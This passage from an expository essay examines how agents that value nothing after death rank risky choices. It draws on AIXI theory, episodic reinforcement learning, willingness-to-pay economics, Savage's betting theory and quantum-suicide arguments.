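where *D* is the policy's expected lifetime, with later steps discounted in the same way as rewards. The constant works like a wage for staying alive, or a charge if it is negative. In Ann's choice between the posting and home, *D* was ten years for one and thirty for the other, so subtracting 1 cost her 10 if she went and 30 if she stayed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is still harmless, because the zero after death stays at zero.

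*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example called the "perilous" environment. At every step, the agent can choose action 1, which is safe and gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which ends the interaction with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on.

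A policy of always choosing the safe action is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Under a policy of always choosing the risky action, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of receiving the first reward, 1/4 of receiving the second and 1/8 of receiving the third. The policy is worth

2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3

The agent chooses the safe action when it gives a reward of 1 and the risky action gives 2. If we subtract 2 from every reward, the safe action gives −1 and the risky one gives 0. The safe policy then has a value of −1 and the risky policy has a value of 0, so the agent takes the risky action at every step until it dies.

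The discounted lifetime *D* is 1 for the safe policy and 1/3 for the risky one, so adding *c* makes the policies worth 1 + c and (2 + c)/3. Their order changes at *c* = −1/2, where the two values are equal.

| Change to the rewards | Safe policy | Risky policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Double them | 2 | 4/3 | Safe |
| Subtract 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| Subtract 2 | −1 | 0 | Risky |
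| Subtract 2, also from the zero after death | −1 | −4/3 | Safe |

In the last row, the policies are back in their original order. The agent now also receives −2 at each step after death, so each policy's value is 2 lower than it was originally.

The same effect occurs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and many tasks, such as games, end. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, examine a technique that subtracts the average reward from every reward to speed up learning. In a task that never ends, this does not affect which policy is best. In a task that can end, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it best to finish as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough constant makes it best to prolong the task.

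The remedy from De Asis and colleagues treats the end of a task as an endless loop with zero reward and shifts that reward along with all the others. If the programmer subtracts *b* from each reward and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the end state gets the value −b/(1 − γ), the discounted total of receiving −b forever. They prove that the best policies stay the same. Without discounting, an endless series of −b has no finite total, so they use another version in which every run of the task loses the same fixed amount however long it lasts.

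The remedy preserves the order the original rewards produced, but it does not determine where death should rank in that order. To settle that, the designer has to decide how much being dead is worth compared with an ordinary step of life.

### Histories that stop

A rule that value stops at death leaves open whether the value that came before it still counts. Leike and Hutter compare two formulas for AIXI's expected reward that differ on this point. The recursive formula counts every reward the agent receives, as Martin and colleagues do. The iterative formula, the original definition of AIXI with an endless future, counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, so if the agent dies, the rewards it has already received count for nothing.

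Leike and Hutter give an example in which the recursive and iterative formulas lead to different choices. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the recursive formula chooses the first action, while one using the iterative formula chooses the second, because the iterative formula assigns zero value to a history that ends. The formulas agree when the agent is certain to live forever. Leike and Hutter don't take a position on the philosophical question of whether an environment can end, but they prefer the recursive formula because a computer can more closely approximate the resulting agent.

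Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any utility function over histories that meets certain mathematical conditions. A history may be endless or may stop at some step. If missing probability is interpreted as death, the probability missing at a step is the probability that the history stops there. The designer has to assign a utility to every stopped history. The usual choice is the sum of the discounted rewards received before it stopped, which is equivalent to giving each later step a reward of zero, but the framework allows other choices.

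This version also removes the problem with constants, provided that the designer adds them to whole histories. The probabilities of all histories, whether they stop or go on forever, add up to one, so adding a constant again doesn't change the agent's choices. The constant changed the agent's choices in the perilous environment because it was added at each step.

To guarantee that a best policy exists, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. They give an example without discounting in which the utility function is not continuous. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best.

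Continuity requires any penalty for dying to shrink towards zero as death moves further into the future, as it does when the designer discounts it. A history that stops after a million steps matches an endless one for all of those steps, so the two must have similar utilities. The designer therefore can't use a penalty that is equally large whenever death comes.

### Reading the missing probability as ignorance

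Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability represents death. A program that stops producing percepts may have stopped making predictions, rather than predicted that the agent will die. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. In the forum post *AIXI with general utility functions*, which introduces the paper, Wyeth writes that he does not think anyone has sufficiently justified interpreting the missing probability as death.

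On Wyeth and Hutter's alternative, the missing probability represents total ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers the credal set, which contains every ordinary probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the agent's own incomplete predictions do. These distributions can assign the missing probability to any continuation of the history, so a policy has a range of expected utilities instead of one. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate the policy with the Choquet integral, a generalised average that here equals the lowest expected utility in the range. The agent therefore picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

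The two readings give the same values when no reward is negative and a reward of zero is possible. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, as does death.

In the perilous environment, however, the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the risky policy worth more than 2/3. Its exact value is 4/3, which is 2/3 from the steps that the environment predicts plus 2/3 from those it doesn't, so the agent now prefers it. But if the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value of the risky policy falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy, even though the perilous environment never gives a reward of 0.

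Ray Solomonoff proposed a third treatment, for prediction, that divides the missing probability among the percepts the agent predicts, in proportion to their probabilities. In the perilous environment, the risky action would then yield 2 for certain at every step. The treatment cannot be applied when death is certain, because there are no predicted percepts to share the probability.

The table applies each treatment to the perilous environment. The safe policy is worth 1 in every row before the subtraction and −1 after it.

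| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy | Risky policy after subtracting 2 | Choice before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, counting all rewards received | 2/3 | 0 | Safe, then risky |
| Death, counting only endless histories | 0 | 0 | Safe, then risky |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 1 | 4/3 | −2/3 | Risky both times |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward 0 | 2/3 | −4/3 | Safe both times |
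| Shared among predicted percepts | 2 | 0 | Risky both times |

Only the two death readings reverse the choice, because they keep the value of the missing steps at zero while the other rewards change. Under the ignorance reading, the worst case changes with the rewards.

The conclusion of Theorem 8 also fails under the ignorance reading. If the agent predicts no percept after an action, that action now has the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever, and no other action can be worth less. An agent with negative rewards therefore no longer has a reason to prefer that action.

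Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that this settles which reading is right. In favour of the ignorance reading, they show that it lets a program approximate the values from below for a wide class of utility functions. Under the death reading, a program cannot generally do this if rewards can be negative. But they point out that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a well-founded way to distribute the missing probability instead. For an agent that really can die, assuming the worst about what follows also seems to conflict with the purpose of the cut-off, which was that nothing after death should count.

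### What a surviving agent believes about its risk

The value of a risky action depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to die, and AIXI has to learn this from experience. Martin and colleagues show that its experience is one-sided. AIXI's estimate of the risk approaches zero if the true environment is computable and carries no risk of death (Theorem 9), but the estimate also falls when the risk is real.

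The argument compares the true, risky environment with a safe twin that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but always produces one, so the agent never dies. Suppose the risk of death in the true environment is 10 per cent at every step. The agent then survives each step with probability 0.9 in the risky environment and 1 in the twin, so each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the risky environment by 0.9. Even if the agent starts out thinking the risky environment a thousand times more probable, it will consider the two about equally probable after surviving 66 steps. Theorem 10 states the general result that, as long as the agent considers the safe twin possible, the odds in favour of the risky environment never rise on any history and fall whenever the agent survives a step that carried a risk of death. The odds never rise because only the agent's death could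 raise them, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

The agent's reasoning is sound, although Martin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. Suppose a thousand agents start in risky environments and one starts in the safe twin, matching the starting odds. After 66 steps, about one of the thousand is still alive, along with the one in the safe twin. A survivor is therefore right to think it is equally likely to be in either kind of environment. This belief looks wrong only to someone who already knows that the environment is risky.

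According to Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its risk at the next step goes to zero as the number of steps grows, if the true environment is computable. This holds for any sequence of actions, but the proof relies on AIXI's particular starting probabilities, so it does not extend to every learning agent of this type. The theorem also describes only the limit. With a constant risk of 10 per cent a step, the probability of surviving forever is zero, so the steady decline in Theorem 10 matters more in practice.

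An agent can become bolder when it values only what happens before its death. If the agent in the perilous environment estimates the risk from action 2 as *p*, and we treat that estimate as fixed, always taking the risky action is worth 2(1 − p)/(1 + p). This is more than 1 when *p* is below one third. An agent that starts with an estimate of 30 per cent takes the risk, and each time it survives, it has more reason to take it again. The true risk is 50 per cent, so it probably won't survive many steps. An agent that starts at 40 per cent plays safe, unless it gives enough weight to what it might learn by trying the risky action.

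The cautious agent's estimate for action 2 need not fall, because it never takes that action. Martin and colleagues give the example of a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other, jumping off, is certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it receives the same percepts in the true environment as it would in the safe twin, and its odds between the two never change. It can become certain that it will go on living while still giving a high probability to dying if it jumped.

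## How does an agent that values nothing after death price risks to its life?

Economists usually express the cut-off at death in terms of money. Suppose Ann has wealth *w* and will die today with probability *p*. If she lives, her money is worth u(w) to her, because she can spend it on things she values. If she dies, she gets a constant utility *D*, however much money she leaves behind. Her expected utility is

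EU = (1 − p) · u(w) + p · D

Under the cut-off, *D* is zero. Menahem Yaari's 1965 article on uncertain lifetimes added the chance of dying to the theory of saving, both for consumers who want to leave money behind and for those who don't. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, use a more general utility U(s, w), where *s* indicates whether the person is dead or alive, so money can keep some value after death.

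The most Ann would pay to reduce her risk by *r* is the amount *m* that leaves her exactly as well off as before. With *D* at zero, this means

(1 − p + r) · u(w − m) = (1 − p) · u(w)

If a safety measure multiplies her chance of survival by 1.2, she will pay up to the point where the utility of her remaining wealth equals the utility of her original wealth divided by 1.2. The same reduction in risk is therefore worth more to her when her chance of survival is low, because it raises that chance by a larger factor.

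### Russian roulette

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a problem that tests whether people price risks in this way, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported it in 1979. Ann has to play Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver. How much would she pay to remove the bullet if the gun holds only one, and how much to remove one bullet if it holds four? In either case, removing the bullet lowers her probability of death by 1/6. In a later version, she can also pay to remove both bullets from a gun that holds two.

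Suppose Ann has 100 units of money. If she lives, her utility is the square root of her money, so it starts at 10.

| What she removes | Chance of survival before | After | Utility of the money she keeps | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only bullet | 5/6 | 1 | 8.33 | 30.6 |
| One of four bullets | 1/3 | 1/2 | 6.67 | 55.6 |
| Both of two bullets | 2/3 | 1 | 6.67 | 55.6 |

The last two prices are equal because both purchases multiply her chance of survival by 1.5. *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on the economist Steven Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, argues for this equality without a formula. Removing both of two bullets from a six-shooter reduces the risk of death from one third to zero, as does removing the only bullet from a three-shooter. Now suppose Ann has a 50 per cent chance of being executed and a 50 per cent chance of having to play with the three-shooter. Her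 payment makes no difference to her if she is executed, so she should offer as much as if she were certain to play. Removing the bullet reduces her total risk from two thirds to one half, as does removing one of four bullets from a six-shooter.

Most people answer differently. They would pay more to remove the only bullet than one of four, and more to remove both of two than one of four. Pratt and Zeckhauser attribute this kind of answer to the certainty effect, in which a change in probability seems more significant if it brings the probability to one or zero. Kahneman and Tversky built the effect into prospect theory, which describes how people choose rather than how they ought to. Defenders of expected utility consider the usual answers mistakes, and The Big Questions suggests that arguably almost nobody is rational in this scenario.

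A defender of the usual answers can reject the step about the execution. *Zeckhauser's roulette*, a post on LessWrong, explains those answers by loss aversion. It describes dying with two bullets in the gun as the fate of a cheapskate who could have saved himself by paying more. With four bullets, the player risks death whether he pays or not.

Expected utility can accommodate a feeling like this if the feeling changes the value of an outcome. Suppose Ann would hate to pay and then die, and gives that outcome a value of −2 instead of 0. Her price for removing one of four bullets falls from 55.6 to 24.9, while the other two prices stay the same because she can't die after paying them. All her answers now match the majority's. However, the standard model doesn't describe her, because she no longer gives every death the same value.

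A commenter on the post objects that dying may not be the same as surviving with no utility, since some experiences are only available to the living. That is a reason to doubt that *D* should be zero, but the last two prices are equal for any constant *D*, provided that money makes no difference to Ann once she is dead.

### How far life stands above death

The prices do depend on how far the utility of living exceeds *D*. If we add 10 to the utility of every outcome in which Ann lives, her starting utility is 20 instead of 10, and removing the only bullet is worth 55.6 to her instead of 30.6. This is the effect, measured in money, of adding a constant to an agent's rewards but not to the zero after its death.

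| Added to every living state | Price of removing the only bullet | Price of removing one of four, or both of two |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 16.0 | 30.6 |
| 0 | 30.6 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 55.6 | 88.9 |
| 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |

In the first row, a life with 100 units of money is no better than death, so Ann pays nothing for safety. In the last row, she would give up everything she has to remove one bullet.

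These versions of Ann would make the same investments. Suppose she can have 49 for certain or take an even chance of 100 or nothing, with the same risk of death either way. The expected utilities, given that she survives, are 7 and 5 in the original version and 17 and 15 after we add 10, so she takes the 49 in both cases. Her choices also match whenever all her options carry the same risk of death. An economist could therefore measure her attitude to financial risk perfectly and still not know how much she would pay to remove a bullet.

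For a very small reduction in risk, her price per unit of risk is

u(w) / ((1 − p) · u′(w))

where u′(w) is the utility of one more unit of money. With 100 units and almost no risk of death, this is 10 / 0.05, or 200. She would therefore pay about 0.02 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, and 10,000 people like her would together pay 200 to prevent one expected death. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life. Adding 10 to every living state doubles it to 400.

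The numerator of the formula contains the level of utility, which most economic models can leave out. The level matters in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007), which proposes an explanation for why people spend a growing share of their income on health. As people grow richer, extra consumption, such as a third car, quickly becomes less valuable. Extra years of life do not lose value in the same way, because a person can spend them enjoying everything else he has.

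Making Ann a hundred times richer shows the same thing. With square-root utility, her price per unit of risk also rises a hundredfold, so she spends the same share of her wealth on safety. With logarithmic utility, which flattens out faster, the price is w · ln w, so she pays two hundred times as much when her wealth rises from 100 to 10,000.

But the logarithm also places death at an arbitrary point. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, setting *D* to zero makes death as good as living with one unit of money. If Ann has 100 euros and we measure her wealth in euros, her price per unit of risk is about 461 euros. If we measure the same wealth in cents, it is about 921 euros. Changing the currency unit adds the same constant to the utility of every living state, which doesn't affect Ann's investment choices but doubles the value of her life. To avoid this, an economist has to specify how much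 money would make life as good as death, which can't be inferred from how she invests.

### The dead-anyway effect

Ann will pay more per unit of risk when her risk is higher because of what Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "dead-anyway" effect. When she pays for safety, she gives up money both in the case where she lives and in the case where she dies. Money has no value to her in the second case, which becomes more likely as her risk rises. Her price per unit of risk is 200 when she is almost safe, 400 at a risk of one half and 2,000 at a risk of 90 per cent. If she is certain to die, she will give up nearly all her money for a one-in-a-million chance of a cure.

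A second effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "high-payment" effect, limits what she spends. As she pays more she becomes poorer, and each remaining unit of money becomes more valuable to her. Imagine a hundred people like Ann, each with wealth of 100 and a 1 per cent risk of death. They would pay about 1.99 each, or 199 in total, to remove the risk. If one of them instead bore the whole risk and was certain to die, she could pay at most 100. But to reduce the risk by only a tenth, the hundred would pay about 20 in total, while the one certain to die would still pay almost 100 for a one-in-ten chance of survival.

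This raises a problem for governments that use people's willingness to pay as a guide to spending on safety. A dying patient spends freely because money is nearly worthless to her, but public money comes from people who will mostly survive and could use it themselves. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew their own risks. If they will all be equally rich, they would want the last dollar spent at each level of risk to reduce risk by the same amount, which saves the most lives for the money. Governments can correct for the problem by multiplying each person's willingness to pay by how much a dollar is worth to that person on average, given the chance of death.

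### Heirs and insurance

The dead-anyway effect weakens if Ann has a bequest motive, that is, if she cares about what her money does after her death. Suppose a unit of money left to her heirs is worth a fraction *b* of what it would be worth to her alive. Death then has utility *b* · √w, and we add 10*b* to the utility of living so that, with 100 units of money, the utility of living is still exactly 10 higher than that of death.

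| Value of money after death, relative to life | The only bullet | One of four | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Half | 30.6 | 39.5 | 55.6 |
| The same | 30.6 | 30.6 | 55.6 |
| One and a half times | 30.6 | 24.9 | 55.6 |

Only the middle price changes, because removing one of four bullets is the only purchase that can leave Ann both poorer and dead. When money is worth the same whether she lives or dies, the dead-anyway effect disappears, and she pays the same to remove one bullet however many are loaded, provided she starts with the same wealth. In the last row, her answers match those that most people give. Pratt and Zeckhauser note that money may be worth more after death to a breadwinner whose family would lose an income. Such a person may buy life insurance for that reason, although tax advantages can also lead people to buy more than their families need.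 The roulette problem excludes these motives by stipulating that the player has no heirs and that any remaining money vanishes at death. People may find these conditions hard to imagine when they answer.

An agent without heirs would want an annuity, which is the opposite of life insurance because it pays only while its owner is alive. Ann can use one to give up money she would have left behind and have more if she survives. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no annuity markets. With four bullets in the gun, a fair contract would exchange Ann's 100 units for 300 if she lives and nothing if she dies. If she can buy such contracts at fair odds whatever her risk, her price for removing one of four bullets falls from 55.6 to 33.3, and her price for removing the only bullet falls from 30.6 to 16.7. Annuities therefore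 make her less willing to spend on safety, but she still pays more when her risk is higher.

Contracts made before anyone knows who will be in danger have a stronger effect. Pratt and Zeckhauser state as a theorem that if people start with identical prospects and can make every such contract at fair odds, their total willingness to pay for a given reduction in risk doesn't depend on how the risk is distributed.

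The basic economic model of saving over a lifetime assumed that people have no bequest motive. A 1963 paper by Albert Ando and Franco Modigliani, quoted by Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, stated that the individual neither expects to receive an inheritance nor wants to leave one. Ando and Modigliani did not think their main results depended on this assumption, but it started a long dispute about why people save.

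It is hard to tell from inheritances whether people meant to leave them, because a person who cares nothing for her heirs may still die with savings she kept in case she lived to a hundred. Kopczuk and Lupton (2007), in *To Leave or Not to Leave*, try to separate the two motives with a model of how elderly single people spend their wealth as they age. Their model has one spending pattern for people with a bequest motive and another for people without one. They estimate both patterns and the share of people in each group together, without deciding in advance who has the motive, for example by looking for people with children.

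Kopczuk and Lupton find that about three quarters of elderly single people have a bequest motive, and that those who have it spend about 25 per cent less on average. They estimate that people in their sample will leave about four fifths of their net wealth to others, and that the motive accounts for only about half of this. The rest would be left over even if nobody wanted to leave anything. Their 2004 version put the share with the motive at roughly 70 per cent, so the estimate changed little in revision, but it depends on how they model spending by people without the motive.

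Kopczuk and Lupton define the bequest motive as a desire to die with positive net worth. Someone might want this because she cares how her children will live after she dies, or because she enjoys knowing, while alive, that she has provided for them. She values something after her death only in the first case, so the figure does not show that three quarters of people reject the cut-off at death.

### Why bets cannot show what the agent believes about its death

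Ann's indifference to money after death also makes her beliefs hard to discover. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory for inferring a person's probabilities from her bets. If Ann would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely.

If Ann is offered a choice between 100 units if she survives an operation and 100 units for her estate if she dies, she chooses the first, even if she is 99 per cent sure that she will die. She would also choose one unit if she survives over a million for her estate if she dies. In Savage's terms, her death is a null event, which means that changing the prize for it never affects her preferences. His theorem assigns every null event a probability of zero, so Ann counts as certain that she will survive.

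Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, separates two reasons for an event to be null. It is "cognitively" null if the person thinks it has no chance of happening, and "conatively" null if nothing she might receive in that event matters to her. Ann's death is conatively null, but she bets as she would if she thought she had no chance of dying. She also satisfies all of Savage's postulates, the conditions on preferences from which he derives the probabilities, so an observer who concludes from her bets that she sees no chance of dying cannot detect the mistake from those bets.

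The algebra is short. If Ann survives with probability *q*, and a bet pays her x(s) when *s* happens and she is alive, the bet is worth

q · Σ p(s | alive) · u(x(s))

Changing *q* multiplies the value of every bet by the same positive number, so it can't change which bet she prefers. Her bets can still show that she thinks "I live and it rains" is twice as likely as "I live and it stays dry", but not how likely either is. Her bets could therefore mislead anyone who relies on her expertise. If Ann is a geologist who lives beneath a volcano and expects to die if it erupts, she will bet against an eruption at any odds, however worried she is.

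If an agent has a bequest motive, its bets give an observer some information about how likely it thinks it is to die, though that information may be distorted. If money is worth half as much to Ann after death and she thinks death and survival equally likely, her small bets will make it look as if she puts her risk of death at one third. The observer can't detect this distortion from the bets alone, because someone who believed the risk was one third and valued money equally in both cases would make the same choices.

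The best-known case of this kind is about someone else's death. The game theorist Robert Aumann sketched it in a 1971 letter to Savage, published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer tries to infer from Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. In one variation Baccelli works through, Smith would be so devastated by her death that money would no longer matter to him. Savage's method would then represent him as certain that she will live, even though he thinks she has an even chance.

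Savage replied that such cases misdescribe the prize. The person receives either "50 dollars and the operation has failed" or "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded", and these may have different utilities. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires preferences over every assignment of prizes to events. Under this description, Smith would have to consider a bet that pays "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded" if the operation fails. Similarly, Ann would have to consider a bet that pays "100 units and I am alive" if she dies.

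In another approach, the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler ask people for their preferences between imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance of "50 dollars and the operation has failed". The probabilities are given, so the answers depend only on utilities, which an observer can then use to work out beliefs from ordinary bets. According to Baccelli, this works for a husband who would enjoy money less after his wife's death. For the devastated husband, and so for Ann, it shows only that the event is null because of what the person values. It doesn't give the event's probability, since ordinary bets still contain no information about it.

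An observer could instead watch what Ann pays to reduce her risk of death. Unlike a bet, such a purchase changes the chance that she dies. One price is not enough to determine both her utility function and how large she thinks the risk is. If she pays 55.6 to remove a bullet from a revolver she has inspected, she may have the original square-root utility and think the gun held four bullets, or she may have the version with 10 added to every living state and think it held one. But the observer can first show her a revolver with exactly one bullet and ask what she would pay to remove it. From her answer, the observer can work out how much more utility she assigns to living than to death, and can then use her price for the revolver she inspected to infer how many bullets she thinks it holds.

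## What if only worlds that contain the agent count?

How much Ann would give up for her safety depends on how much more she values living than death, and the cut-off sets that difference by giving her absence a value of zero. A designer could instead give her absence another constant value, exclude every outcome in which she is absent, or leave those outcomes unranked against the rest.

Suppose Ann can have a life worth 6 for certain, or take a gamble that gives her an even chance of a life worth 10 and otherwise kills her immediately.

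| Treatment of her absence | Safe option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth zero | 6 | 5 | Safe |
| Worth a constant, here 4 | 6 | 7 | Gamble |
| Ignored | 6 | 10 | Gamble |
| Not compared with life | 6 | No single value | No ranking |

If her absence is worth *c*, the gamble is worth 5 + c/2, so she takes it whenever *c* is above 2. To ignore her absence, she conditions on her existence, which means that she averages only over the outcomes in which she lives:

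V = Σ p(w) · u(w) / P(Ann lives)

The sum covers only the outcomes that contain Ann, and is then divided by their total probability. For the gamble, the sum is half of 10, and dividing by one half gives 10. If the risk of death rises to 99 per cent, the sum falls to 0.1 and the divisor to 0.01, so the gamble is still worth 10. If outcomes without her are instead valued at zero, Ann accepts the gamble only if the risk is below 40 per cent. That limit rises to two thirds if they are valued at 4.

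No constant has the same effect as conditioning. For Ann to accept the gamble at every risk short of certainty, *c* would have to be at least 6, but then she would find certain death at least as good as the safe option. Conditioning leaves the value of certain death undefined, because there are no worlds containing her to average over. For any other option, it in effect gives her absence the same value that the option has for her if she lives.

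Conditioning does avoid the problem of choosing a constant. If we subtract 3 from the value of both lives but leave death at zero, then without conditioning the safe option is worth 3 and the gamble 3.5, so Ann switches to the gamble. The conditional values become 3 and 7, in the same order as before.

But conditioning can make Ann's choice between plans depend on when she evaluates them. Suppose a coin toss comes first. Tails gives her a life worth 0. Heads lets her choose between the safe option, worth 6, and a riskier gamble that has a one-in-four chance of giving her a life worth 10 and otherwise kills her. Before the toss, a plan to play safe is worth 3. A plan to gamble is worth only 2, because the chance of dying after heads makes the life worth 0 a larger share of the cases in which she survives. Once the coin has landed heads, the gamble is worth 10 and the safe option is still worth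 6, so she abandons her plan to play safe.

### Zero in every world without the agent

Death removes Ann from part of a history, but a world can also lack her altogether. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* defines an operation for this case called indexicalisation. It takes any utility function F and produces a new one, IF:

IF(w) = F(w) where w contains you, and IF(w) = 0 everywhere else

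A companion operation, J, keeps only what the operation I discards, so IF + JF = F. Indexicalising a purely selfish function changes nothing, since someone who cares only about her own money already gives the same value to every world without her. It does change an altruistic function, since an indexical altruist cares about everybody's welfare, but only in worlds where she exists.

Counting only worlds that contain the agent differs from cutting off value at the agent's death. Ann exists whichever of her three projects she funds, so if she indexicalises "the most good", she still funds the sea wall, whose benefits all come after she dies. To make indexicalising work as a cut-off, a designer would have to apply it to each moment instead of each world.

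The commenter warns that the operation is "ill-conditioned", because the zero becomes important once you can influence the probability that you exist. If we replace the zero with a constant *C*, an option's expected utility is

EU = Σ p(w) · F(w) + C · P(you do not exist)

where the sum covers the worlds that contain you. If every option leaves you equally likely to exist, the last term is the same for all of them and can't affect your choice. That is the situation in the post's own problem, in which people who may or may not have company decide what to pay for a ticket, so the commenter sets the constant to zero for convenience.

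Suppose a laboratory reads a machine's program before building it, and builds it only if the program would accept a certain job. The machine's goal is for people to have as many healthy years as possible. If the program would accept, people will get 50. If it would refuse, the laboratory will build a better machine instead, and people will get 400.

Under the original function, the program refuses. Under the indexicalised one, accepting is worth 50 and refusing is worth 0, so it accepts, and people lose 350 healthy years. With *C* at 100 it would refuse, but the 400 years would play no part in that choice because the operation has already discarded them. The result depends entirely on whether *C* is above or below 50, and the designer cannot work out where to set *C* from the value the program places on people's health.

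### The argument from many worlds

The best-known defence of conditioning comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. The branches have different weights, which take the place of the probabilities in ordinary physics.

Suppose a quantum event settles Ann's gamble. In one branch she has a life worth 10, and in the other she is dead. If she should care only about branches that contain a successor of hers, she should value the gamble at 10, as though her survival were certain. Philosophers call this the quantum suicide argument. Peter J. Lewis argued in 2000 that a version of the many-worlds interpretation leads to this conclusion, which he considered absurd. David Lewis reasoned similarly in a 2001 lecture, published after his death as *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*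 (2004). He thought the conclusion was a reason to hope the theory is false, but not a reason to believe it is.

The view that only worlds containing the agent count combines a claim about physics, that every outcome happens, with a claim about value, that Ann should weigh only the outcomes in which she has a successor. Papineau (2003), in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, points out that someone can accept the physics and still weigh every branch, including those where she is dead. Ann would then treat danger under the many-worlds interpretation exactly as she would under ordinary thinking, and if death has a utility of zero, she plays safe.

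Papineau looks for a reason to count only successors and finds none that works. One candidate is that only experiences have value, so a branch without experiences is worth nothing. He replies that a person can sensibly want his secret garden to flourish after his death even if nobody will ever see it. Even someone who values only experiences should think a future without them is worse than one with good ones, and expected utility requires only that comparison. The same reason would also apply if there were only one world, and nobody thinks it shows that people should ignore ordinary risks of death.

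Another candidate concerns probability. Peter J. Lewis holds that Ann should give survival a probability of 100 per cent beforehand, because her only successor will be certain afterwards of having survived. Papineau sees no reason for Ann to share that certainty beforehand, when half the weight still lies on the branch where she dies.

The conclusion would follow if branches existed only where a mind experienced them, since there would then be no branch without Ann. But most versions of the interpretation don't make branches depend on minds, and Peter J. Lewis meant his argument to cover those versions too. Papineau adds that other people's minds could sustain the branch in which Ann dies. On that theory, an action that risked one person's life would be dangerous, but an action likely to destroy all sentient life would not be.

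In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) defends the other side, though only for idealised cases in which death comes at the same instant as the branching. He answers the point about probability by arguing that, since every outcome happens, the theory contains no objective probabilities before the event, only weights. The two sides disagree about how a person should use those weights. The philosopher David Wallace has derived a rule for using them from axioms of rational choice, but as O'Brien observes, the derivation starts from a given set of possible rewards, so it cannot settle whether oblivion belongs in that set.

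O'Brien also insists that Ann leaves out the branches without her rather than valuing them at zero. They do not bear on her question, which is what her successors will experience. He compares this to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. Your income in the futures where you remain childless is irrelevant to the answer.

This comparison seems to count against conditioning as a rule for choosing. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't ignore the childless futures, as they could if they only wanted to know what home the child would have. Ann can reasonably ask, "How well off will I be if I survive?", and the answer is 10. But she needs a further reason to base her choice about the gamble on that answer alone. The physics doesn't provide one, because conditioning gives 10 whether the even chance comes from a branching universe or an ordinary coin. Many worlds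 adds a guarantee that some successor exists, which matters only to someone who already cares about having a successor somewhere and not about how much of the total weight has one.

O'Brien accepts that there may be no fact about which preference is right, although he finds the case for counting only successors more psychologically tenable. He also limits that case to the part of a person's utility that comes from her own experience. If Ann's death would cost her sister 12 on Ann's scale, that loss counts in full in every branch. The gamble is then worth 10 − 6 = 4, so Ann chooses the safe option.

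Even a purely selfish agent that conditions on its existence has reason to avoid most dangers, because most of them can leave it alive but harmed. If a gamble offers a 10 per cent chance of a life worth 10, a 40 per cent chance of a badly injured life worth 2 and a 50 per cent chance of death, its conditional value is 1.8 divided by 0.5, or 3.6, which is well below 6.

### Updating on one's own existence

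Conditioning is a rule for valuing options, but it resembles the harmless practice of learning a fact and dropping the possibilities it excludes. Every agent can observe that it exists, though it is less clear how much anyone learns from that observation.

Papineau denies that surviving a quantum risk would be evidence for many worlds. He argues that the theory guarantees a survivor but makes it no more likely that *I* am the one who survives. O'Brien objects that this argument requires a fact about who I am beyond my memories and psychology. Without such a fact, "I" simply refers to the survivor afterwards, so the survivor learns nothing new from "I am the survivor."

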